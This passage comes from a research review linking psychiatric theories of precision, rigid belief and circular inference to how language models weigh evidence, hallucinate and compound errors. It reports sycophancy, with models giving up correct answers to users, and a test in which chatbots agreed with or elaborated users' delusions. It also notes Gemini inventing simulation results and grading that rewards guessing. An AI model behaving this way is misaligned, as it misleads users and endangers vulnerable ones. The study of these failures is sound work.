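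Temperature can change a long reply indirectly, and a low setting can make looping more likely. But changing the temperature can't correct a false answer that has the highest score, and lowering it makes that answer more likely to appear.

### The sharpness of attention

Attention is a more promising place to look because it mixes information while the network is still computing its answer. An attention head uses a softmax to convert its relevance scores into weights, and this softmax can have its own temperature. According to *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025), a very high temperature gives all tokens equal weight, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the weight to a single token.

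Suppose an attention head assigns scores of 2 and 1 to two tokens that carry the values 10 and 0. The weighted average is 7.3 at an attention temperature of 1, 8.8 at 0.5 and 6.2 at 2. The sharpness of attention, unlike sampling temperature, therefore changes what later layers receive and could change which answer the model ranks highest.

Developers can adjust this sharpness by changing the attention temperature. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), each layer computes its own temperature from its current activity, within fixed limits because performance suffers if the value drifts too far. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) adjusts the temperature while the model runs, according to how spread out the attention weights are.

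Sharpness still differs from precision because it determines how exclusively an attention head relies on the tokens with the highest scores, and those scores measure relevance rather than reliability. A false statement about Paris is highly relevant to a question about Paris. The attention weights within a head also add up to 1, so they divide attention among parts of the context and don't directly set how much the context counts against knowledge stored in the network's parameters.

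An attention head's individual scores could encode precision, though the work on attention temperature does not establish that they do. A head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, so if each score were the logarithm of a source's precision, the head would calculate exactly the precision-weighted average of the evidence. A researcher could test this by making a source less reliable but no less relevant and checking whether its score fell.

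### Trained knowledge against the context

The third candidate is how heavily a model relies on patterns from training relative to information in the current context. These correspond more directly to a prior and evidence, and researchers have found a way to change the balance between them inside a model.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models false statements such as "Paris is in England", along with an instruction to follow the context or ignore it. After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 gave the right answer under both instructions 85% to 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues then copied internal activity between prompts that differed only in the instruction, to find where the network represents the choice. In each model they found a single direction, in one layer, that controls whether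 the answer comes from the context or from training. This direction also worked in versions of the models that had not been trained on the task, and in prompts with no instruction.

Later work supports the idea of a general control. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that steering along one direction shifts answers smoothly between trained and contextual knowledge across several types of conflict between the two, with mixed or hesitant answers in between. A smooth shift resembles a change in precision more than an abrupt switch would. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found a similar vector that works across 27 kinds of factual relation, although it is easier to get a model to copy from its context than to recall what it learned.

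In the precision formula, the weights depend on the reliability of both the prior and the evidence, but models do not always behave this way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which models accepted fluent false passages 96% of the time. Passages made incoherent by a swapped name were less persuasive, so the quality of the evidence does matter. The certainty of the prior mattered much less. When a single passage contradicted a model's training, four out of five models followed the passage in 97% to 100% of cases where their confidence in the trained answer was low, and in 94% to 99% where it was high. An ideal observer with a strong prior would follow the passage much less often.

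An even more basic failure is changing a correct answer because of an unrelated passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites research in which, in over 60% of such cases, six models abandoned the answer they had given without context. Irrelevant evidence should not affect an answer, whatever the precision of the prior.

### Locating and reducing the prior

A model can also stick to common words and numbers when the context fully determines the right answer. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied this in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using three simple tasks:

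- Counting: say how many identical letters a list contains.
- Shift cipher: decode a word by moving each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet.
- Acronyms: join the first letters of several words.

The model's answers were biased towards round numbers and common words. In one cipher problem, it correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". When counting, it was accurate for some multiples of ten but scored 0% for most other lengths.

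To locate the prior, Zhang and colleagues had the model guess an answer before it saw the coded word. They then converted each layer's activity into scores for possible answers and checked whether the scores resembled the guesses. For most layers, the scores resembled the guesses on nearly all questions or on none. The prior therefore seems to be concentrated in some layers, which suggests that it can be separated from the computation of the answer.

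They next tried to reduce its influence. One method added an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge. Another briefly trained the model further, either throughout or in a single layer. None of the test answers appeared in that training, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

| Accuracy | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
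| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Further training | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Further training, one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction improved the model's answers without explaining how to count or form an acronym, so the model must already have been able to do more than its earlier answers suggested. Further training could have taught it new skills, but the training helped much less with multiplication and with writing out a given number of letters, where no answer is common enough to bias the model's output. After the training, counting errors depended on the length of the list and no longer on whether the number was round.

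Zhang and colleagues also tried the direction from Minder and colleagues, but accuracy was no better than without it, at 9.5% in counting and 3.9% in acronyms. So the direction that makes a model accept a false statement about Paris doesn't overcome its preference for round numbers. "The prior" in a language model seems to include at least two influences that respond to different interventions. Psychosis research has similarly had to separate priors at different levels.

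### Frequent associations and wrong answers

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends this explanation to questions that require more reasoning. Suppose someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there, because short distances and walking often appear together in ordinary text.

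In their theory, two associations compete to determine the answer. If the misleading one is 20 times as frequent in the training text and each leads to its own answer equally reliably, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the right one. This result assumes that the prompt does not favour the correct association, which means setting E to zero in the precision formula. Hu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the prompt have a limited effect. If it favoured the correct association by a factor of 5, the wrong answer would still be 4 times as likely as the right one.

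Hu and colleagues' main test consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. When models had only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% wrong with little reasoning and 6.2% with more. They also asked separately about the facts needed to decide. In its low-reasoning setting, Claude gave both facts correctly for 61% of the main-test questions it got wrong.

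The models therefore often had the knowledge they needed, but this doesn't prove that a strong prior overrode it. A model may have failed to recall the decisive fact at the right moment, in which case it had no evidence to underweight. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

A second test, of 500 everyday choices, avoids this problem because each prompt contains the constraint that determines the right choice. GPT-5.2 chose wrongly in 8.8% of cases and DeepSeek in 36.4%. These errors are better evidence that familiar associations can outweigh the context.

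The link to pretraining frequency remains a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used Wikipedia page views, page length and links to estimate each scientist's fame. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a preference for familiar names would predict. They suggest that the relevant frequency is that of a particular association, such as the one between a person and an award, but they did not measure it. An experiment that varied how often an association appeared in training would be a much stronger test.

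### Hallucination and confabulation

Engineers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, while a confabulation is a false memory that fills a gap, without intent to deceive. Confabulation is common in severe memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome. De Boer and colleagues argue that confabulation is the better comparison for language models, because the models' errors involve no perception. They don't count errors repeated from training data as confabulation, since the model is then just misinformed.

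They find the likeness in behaviour, not in mechanism. People and models both fill gaps with coherent details, and leading questions can mislead both. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, either may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. But human confabulation reflects failures to track where a memory came from, when something happened or whether a recollection is plausible. Language models cannot fail in this way because they have no episodic memory, the memory of personally experienced events. The scientist questions also complicate the behavioural comparison, because many of the errors occurred where the model had the relevant knowledge.

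De Boer and colleagues apply the comparison with hallucination only to speech recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody said. This happens more often when the recording is silent or unclear, and people who hear voices are also more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. An ideal observer would also rely on its prior when the evidence is poor, so Whisper's errors do not show that it gives its prior too much weight, although they seem to fit the strong-prior theory. Its prior may instead make speech too likely in a silent recording.

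The resemblance between Whisper's errors and the voices patients hear can be misleading. In one study, 38% of Whisper's invented passages contained violence, sexual innuendo or other harmful material, and hallucinated voices are often threatening too. De Boer and colleagues attribute Whisper's content to statistical patterns in its training data, not to emotion or a sense of threat.

They also propose borrowing from therapy, in which patients learn to question whether a perception makes sense and whether others share it. One suggested equivalent is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Hu and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 at separating wrong answers from right ones, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.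 Checking the answers against an outside source, both scientists' full profiles, scored 0.99.

### Training and grading that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of hallucination that doesn't require a fault in how models weigh evidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

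Kalai and colleagues observe that a pretrained model can't distinguish a true birthday from a false one if it has seen too little about the person, because birthdays follow no pattern that would help. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

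The proof applies to models that are well calibrated, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often they are right. Such a model may assign a probability of about 1/365 to every date and still state a false one when the program draws a token. Its uncertainty is appropriate, and the error comes from having to name a date. A false statement alone is therefore not enough to diagnose aberrant precision.

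Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models need not hallucinate, since post-training could teach them to say "I don't know". They blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong.

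Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

The two explanations predict different errors. Guessing should produce errors mainly on rare facts, with answers that vary between attempts, and rewarding abstention should reduce them. An overly strong prior should produce the same familiar answer even when the context contains the right one. The birthdays fit guessing, while "infield" fits an overly strong prior. Kalai and colleagues attribute some counting errors to the way models split words into tokens, but this wouldn't explain a preference for multiples of ten. For false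 answers to factual questions with no evidence in the prompt, guessing is the simpler explanation and should be the default.

### Language models as active inference agents

Active inference is a broader theory that treats perception and action as two ways to reduce prediction error. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) propose in *Predictive Minds* that language models are atypical active inference agents. Training corresponds to perception, because the model adjusts itself to predict text. Its replies are actions, because they affect users and may end up in the training data of later models. Language models are atypical because this loop from action back to perception is slow and mostly open.

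Kulveit and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to the strangeness of the training data. Human perception stays anchored to one place and time, whereas a model learns from fragments of fiction, news and conversation in no particular order. If someone in a text draws a sword and threatens heretics, the scene could come from a history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A model that has to predict all of these will sometimes continue the text as the wrong one. They suggest presenting training documents in a more stable context, and developers could test whether this helps.

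They also compare a model's failure to separate its own output from its input with delusion of control, in which patients can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. A model's earlier words become part of its input, but chat systems now usually mark which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant, so the model has the information needed to tell them apart. A fair test would vary these markers and measure whether this makes models more likely to treat their own earlier claims as independent evidence.

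Much of the rest redescribes what engineers already know, since pretraining minimises prediction error by design. The theory also fits a model in use less well, because the model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. It can respond to new text in its context, but it isn't learning to reduce prediction error as an organism does. More distinctively, Kulveit and colleagues expect that if developers continually train later models on the consequences of their own replies, those models will become more aware of themselves and start changing the world to match their predictions. An ordinary account of training on user feedback would also predict that models learn to influence users, but towards whatever earns reward. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need a case where the most predictable outcome differs from the most rewarded one.

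## Rigid beliefs and evidence counted twice

A person may keep a belief despite strong contrary evidence because they give the new evidence too little weight, or because they have counted the old evidence several times and become far too sure. Psychiatrists have proposed theories of both faults. Language models show something like both, as well as the opposite fault of dropping a correct answer as soon as someone objects.

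### What counts as a rigid belief

Belief rigidity means changing a belief less than the evidence warrants, so measuring it requires a standard for how much change is warranted. Bayes' rule provides one. In log odds it is a simple sum, and a factor k can express how strongly a system responds to the evidence:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + k × log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. A system with k = 1 follows Bayes' rule. A system with k below 1 is rigid, and one with k above 1 overreacts.

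A belief can barely move without being rigid. Suppose two people see evidence that is four times as likely if their belief is wrong as if it is right. One starts at 99% confidence after long experience and falls to 96%, as Bayes' rule requires. The other starts at 80% and should fall to 50%, but falls only to 67%, which corresponds to k = 0.5. Only the second person is rigid, despite moving much further, because they moved less than Bayes' rule requires.

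A model can repeat an answer even when its belief has changed. For example, a model that gives "France" a probability of 0.9 before a correction and 0.6 after it will probably still answer "France". A model can also apologise and reword its answer while its probabilities stay the same. Researchers therefore try to measure probabilities instead of answers. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates that researchers elicit from it, and assumes nothing about what the model represents internally.

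### Relaxed beliefs and canalization

The best-known theory of rigid beliefs came out of research on psychedelic drugs. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposes that many disorders involve high-level priors with too much precision, such as a fixed negative view of oneself. According to the theory, whose name stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", LSD and psilocybin lower that precision for a few hours. In the earlier example with a prior of 0 and evidence of 10, lowering the prior's precision from 4 to 1 raises the estimate from 2 to 5. The same experience therefore changes the belief more, and the change may outlast the drug.

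Carhart-Harris and Friston also describe this as a landscape in which beliefs are valleys. The drug makes the valleys shallower, so the brain moves between states more freely. As the drug wears off, the valleys deepen again, perhaps in different places.

Psychedelics that bind more strongly to a particular serotonin receptor are more potent, and drugs that block the receptor greatly weaken their effects. This is good evidence that psychedelics act at that receptor, but it doesn't show that they lower the precision of beliefs. The theory also implies a danger, because misleading evidence can change a weaker prior as easily as good evidence can. Heightened suggestibility and paranoid thinking are among the effects that Carhart-Harris and Friston set out to explain.

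Canalization is an account of how beliefs become rigid. The biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term in 1942, using the image of a ball rolling down a slope lined with valleys. According to the critical essay *Reflections on Canalization and Psychopathology*, Carhart-Harris, Friston and colleagues argue that people develop habits of thought in response to adversity, and that repetition deepens these habits until they persist "despite, rather than because of, evidence".

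The essay calls canalization a descriptive metaphor. The same image of a valley represents a precise prior, an attractor and a strengthened connection between neurons. Researchers can test specific hypotheses about each of these, but not the image itself. The theory's proponents also accept that a disorder may be Bayes-optimal for someone with a particular history. If so, researchers can't tell a rigid belief from a justified one by the depth of its valley.

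A later refinement called Deep CANAL uses ideas from deep learning to separate two landscapes, one for inference, in which the brain settles on an interpretation of the present situation, and one for learning, which slowly changes the brain's connections. Either can be too canalized or not canalized enough, so more flexibility isn't always healthier.

This seems to match the difference between a language model that is stuck within one conversation and one whose weights favour the same belief in every conversation. Starting a new conversation distinguishes the two cases. Deep CANAL borrowed from neural networks, so some resemblance is to be expected. There is also an important difference between people and language models. In a person, each bout of brooding may strengthen the connections that make the next one more likely. A language model's weights are fixed during use, so a model that has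 been stuck for a hundred turns carries nothing over to the next user unless developers train on the transcript or the system saves notes from it. Deep CANAL is useful for asking whether a model's rigidity lies in the conversation or in the weights, but it doesn't predict which models will be rigid.

### Testing models against Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured something very close to k. In one example, they give a model a sentence beginning "My favourite author is" and compare the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then add the remark that the speaker prefers social observers. To work out how far the odds should move, they measure the probability the model gives this remark after each author's name.

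They tested pretrained models from five families, with up to 14.8 billion parameters. Every model updated too little. In the ten models they describe in most detail, k ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 and was usually higher in larger models. With k at 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 2.

That looks like widespread rigidity, but the method may exaggerate it. The shortfall was greatest when the model assigned a very low probability to the wording of the evidence. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the relationship, even in a model that updates correctly.

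Newer models do much better when they can reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds in which eight kinds of protein give different results in six experiments. The prompt contains all the relevant probabilities, so an exact answer exists. Five models answering without reasoning strayed far from it after a few experiments. The better ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so they were not consistently rigid. With reasoning, three of these models came very close to the exact answer.

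In a harder version of the task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its estimates were accurate. At least in this task, the models updated poorly because they lacked the means to do the calculations, so an overly precise prior isn't needed to explain the errors.

Calculating from stated probabilities is easier than judging evidence in ordinary language. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models deciding whether to convict a defendant departed from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude matched the rule. But in 99.0% and 95.6% of cases respectively, they treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses,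 which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Evidence like that should make anyone certain, so the test was too easy to show much about how the models handle weaker evidence.

Psychiatrists often study rigidity with reversal learning, in which a participant learns that one option is usually rewarded and the experimenter then switches the options without warning. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* describes a version that combined a deck of cards with the direction of another person's gaze. Patients with schizophrenia performed worse overall and relied more on the gaze. The task would suit language models because an experimenter can delete the pre-switch trials from the model's context. If the model keeps choosing the old option only when those trials are present, the cause is in its context.

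### Changing an answer under criticism

A model can hold to its answer too firmly and also be too easily swayed on the same question. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a city, and calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was invented, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some versions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

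When Gemma could not see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, it switched 85.0% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, it should switch only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With an adviser that was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

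On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, but an overreaction of that size would take it to 37%. Agreement had close to the right effect, at 1.10 times the Bayesian amount.

When Gemma could see its own answer, it was far less likely to change it, switching in only 39.2% of cases when the adviser disagreed. With no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high when it could see its answer, and had almost no error when it could not. Simple copying doesn't fully explain this. In an easier task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time.

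When Gemma could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its final confidence was only about 9 points too high. Testing only this condition might have made the model seem close to rational. Gemma's knowledge of geography was the same throughout, so a single setting for the strength of the prior can't explain these results.

### Yielding to users

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy mainly to preference training, because raters tend to favour responses that match their own beliefs. They cite a test with mathematical and medical questions in which models gave up a correct answer for a user's wrong one in 14.66% of cases. In another test, models under sustained pressure typically gave way within a few turns.

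When a model gives in to a user, preference training should be the default explanation because it is simpler than a fault in precision. It fits Kumaran and colleagues' results less well, because the advice came from another model, which had no feelings to protect, and agreeing with it brought no obvious reward.

Users sometimes provide good evidence, so a model that changes its answer is not necessarily being sycophantic. BASIL therefore compares the change in a model's probabilities with the change that Bayes' rule requires. A developer who simply penalised models for changing their answers during training would make them rigid instead of sycophantic.

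### Entrenchment during reasoning

Reasoning helps models calculate, but it may also reinforce whatever view they started with. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test based on the fact that a Bayesian can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. If a model's first estimate is 70%, its estimate after reasoning should still be 70% on average. If estimates of 70% instead tend to rise to 80%, and estimates of 30% tend to fall to 20%, reasoning is pushing the model further in the direction it already favoured, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

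The test alone cannot show that the pattern is a fault, because moving the first estimates towards the extremes would improve them if they were too cautious. Researchers also have to check the final estimates against what happened.

A similar ambiguity affects experiments that interrupt a model's reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 240 interruptions in a grid task. At each one, the experimenters added a sentence in which the model appeared to notice that a different move was correct. The added sentence had less effect the further the reasoning had progressed (correlation −0.44). But it gave no reason for the other move, and a bare assertion should have less effect on a model that has already examined the grid carefully.

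A model also has to detect an error before it can correct it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four models rated their confidence as they reasoned, but these ratings rarely reflected their errors. When the experimenters inserted a low confidence rating at the point of an error, it did influence what the models wrote next.

### Circular inference

Circular inference means counting the same information more than once. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a hypothesis and receives evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 2. Counting the evidence once gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, while counting it five times gives odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%.

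If contrary evidence of equal strength then arrives and both people count it once, the first returns to 50%, while the second goes down to odds of 16 to 1, which is still 94%. The second person looks rigid despite having updated on the new evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Someone can therefore seem equally stubborn because they refuse to update or because they overcounted earlier evidence.

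Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève applied this idea to schizophrenia in 2013. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) explains the underlying algorithm, belief propagation, in which higher levels of a network send expectations down and lower levels send sensory evidence up. Each level has to leave out whatever it has just received from the other, or the other level will count its own information as new. In the theory, inhibitory neurons cancel this repeated information. As *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019) explains, too much excitation relative to inhibition lets it through.

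Counting an expectation more than once makes people see what they already expect, while counting sensory evidence more than once leads them to form expectations from what they see. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested both possibilities with 25 patients and 25 healthy volunteers. Participants judged which of two lakes a red fish came from. The prior was the fisherman's preference between the lakes, shown by the sizes of two baskets, and the evidence was the proportion of red fish in each lake.

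The task can distinguish overcounting from faulty weighting. In Jardri and colleagues' weighted model, participants could give a source less than full weight but could not count it more than once. Patients' confidence sometimes rose more steeply than the evidence justified, and the effect of the evidence depended on the prior. Both are signs of circular inference, and a circular model fitted the data much better than the weighted model, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. Patients overcounted the sensory evidence far more than volunteers, and those who overcounted it most had more severe hallucinations and delusions.

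Later research supports part of this picture. In *Taking others into account* (2021), 35 patients overcounted what they had seen for themselves and gave too little weight to other people's choices. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* suggests that this overcounting isn't common to all psychiatric conditions. Healthy people also show some circularity, as *Circular inference in bistable perception* notes, so any difference is one of degree.

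In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, people with more psychotic-like experiences revised their estimates more in response to the latest advice. The researchers found that circular inference could explain this, but so could three other theories. The result also fits poorly with the evidence from the patients who gave too little weight to other people.

### A model's own output as evidence

Language models can make a related mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict the expert's choice. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

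The trouble starts when the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with a probability of 1/2. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

The right answer is still 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which is evidence about what the action causes but not about what would have led an expert to choose it. The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is.

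Here a guess counts as an observation, whereas in circular inference in schizophrenia a person counts a real observation too many times. Both involve a failure to keep track of where information came from.

The analysis applies to pretraining. Biographers usually know the dates of birth they give. If a model samples a date at random and then continues the text as a biographer would, it treats its own guess as an expert's knowledge. Gemma's extra confidence after seeing its own answer is a measured effect of this general kind. The mistake is not inevitable, because developers can also train models on their own outputs, and Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training signals can teach a system to treat its actions as interventions.

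### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that errors carried over from earlier turns would not count as new mistakes.

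They then rewrote the history to contain a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 performed well with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

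Overcounted evidence can't explain this, because a wrong total at turn 40 is not evidence of which number to add at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the pattern in their context, which looked like the work of someone who makes mistakes. This fits well with Ortega and colleagues' theory, in which the model's own errors act as evidence about a hidden cause, here the sort of writer producing the text. The theory explains why continuing the pattern is a mistake, and a psychiatric term would add nothing to that explanation.

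Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have the problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning can therefore break one kind of feedback loop, but it may strengthen another if it entrenches the model's first opinion.

The effect is harder to isolate in agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that agents that make more errors succeed less often, including advanced commercial models, but acknowledges that a difficult task could cause both the errors and the failure. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), however, agents that had already recovered from one error went on to recover from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of those of the same type. A corrected mistake in the context may therefore help a model, even if uncorrected mistakes are harmful.

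Memory can extend the loop beyond a single task. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes agents that derive general rules from their experience and save them. A saved rule influences what the agent does next, and the agent may then derive new rules from the record of those actions. One unlucky experience could therefore lead to several rules that each look like separate evidence.

The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes two safeguards against this sort of overcounting. It removes the current probability from the model's notes before the model assesses a new piece of evidence, so that estimate can't influence the assessment. It can also raise each likelihood ratio to a power below 1. If five reports all repeat one observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 32, and a power of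 0.2 brings this back to 2.

### When a user and a chatbot reinforce each other

A user and a chatbot can create the same loop between them. Suppose a user starts at even odds and takes a stranger's remark as weak evidence of a secret message, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The user's confidence rises to 67%. A chatbot then calls the idea plausible, and the user counts this as independent evidence of the same strength, which raises their confidence to 80%. The user returns sounding more convinced, and the chatbot agrees again. After four rounds of agreement, the user is 97% sure, even though the stranger's remark is still the only evidence.

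The value of the chatbot's agreement as evidence depends on how often it would have agreed if the idea were false. If it endorses 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should make the user more confident. If it endorses 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and the user's confidence should not change. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore most misleading to users who don't know it is sycophantic.

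Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest how the chatbot's side might develop. The chatbot may question the idea at first and give way when the user objects. Its concession stays in the context as its own earlier answer, and models tend to keep an answer they can see. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this sequence, but an easy test would be to delete the concession and check whether the chatbot questions the idea again.

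In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots respond to users who are developing delusions. A clinician wrote 16 conversations, each with 12 user messages. In each, the user begins with loneliness, curiosity or anxiety, starts to form a delusional idea, becomes fixed on it and finally proposes to act on it. In half of the conversations the user states the delusion and any harmful plan openly, and in the other half the user hides them behind innocent-sounding requests.

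They ran the conversations with eight models, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies. A reply scored 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for carrying on without confirming or denying it, and 2 for agreeing or elaborating. The average score was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.88. These figures imply that the models challenged the delusion in a little over 40% of replies and supported it in about a third.

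Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average, at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, at 1.34. Across all models, only 37% of the relevant replies suggested seeking help, and 51 of the 128 conversations contained no such suggestion. The models did worse when the user hid the delusion, and those conversations may be closer to real ones.

The experiment shows that some widely used chatbots reinforced delusions in 2025, but it did not test how the chatbots' replies affected the user's beliefs. The clinician wrote the user's messages in advance, so they expressed growing conviction whatever the chatbot said. Testing mutual reinforcement would require a user whose beliefs respond to the chatbot, either a simulated patient or a volunteer discussing a harmless false belief. Having clinicians check the scores would also help, because a single language model assigned all of them.

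### Objections to the term "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" refers to a condition in users, not in chatbots. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues define it as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Nielsen and Osler (2026) object in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that this definition is far too broad. It would include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly after using a chatbot but has not lost touch with reality.

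They also object to grouping patients by what their delusions are about. The belief that one's neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. A belief that a chatbot is divine could likewise have several causes. Religious, romantic and persecutory delusions are much older than chatbots, and Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" for cases like these.

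The strongest reply is that earlier technologies featured in delusions but didn't help to build them, since a television couldn't answer a viewer who believed it was sending messages. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues argue that a recognised name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and help researchers count cases consistently. But they prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the illness. Even "psychosis" may be too broad, since most reported cases involve delusions and few involve hallucinations or disordered thinking.

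Nielsen and Osler agree that chatbots may do something new, which they call existential drift. A user's view of reality can become increasingly private while they still feel that they share a world with someone, because the chatbot keeps responding as if they do. This could happen without any delusion, so counting false beliefs would not detect it.

It is still unclear whether chatbots cause psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of these conditions. The estimate doesn't distinguish people who became ill because of the chatbot from those who were already ill when they began using it or were not ill at all.

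## Attractors and conversations that settle into fixed patterns

The valleys of canalization are a metaphor, but mathematics can describe exactly how a system settles into one state and stays there. Neuroscientists have used this mathematics to explain why people with schizophrenia lose track of a thought and why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep returning to the same one. Other researchers have applied it to language models, because conversations between copies of the same model sometimes drift towards the same strange ending.

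### Fixed points, cycles and basins

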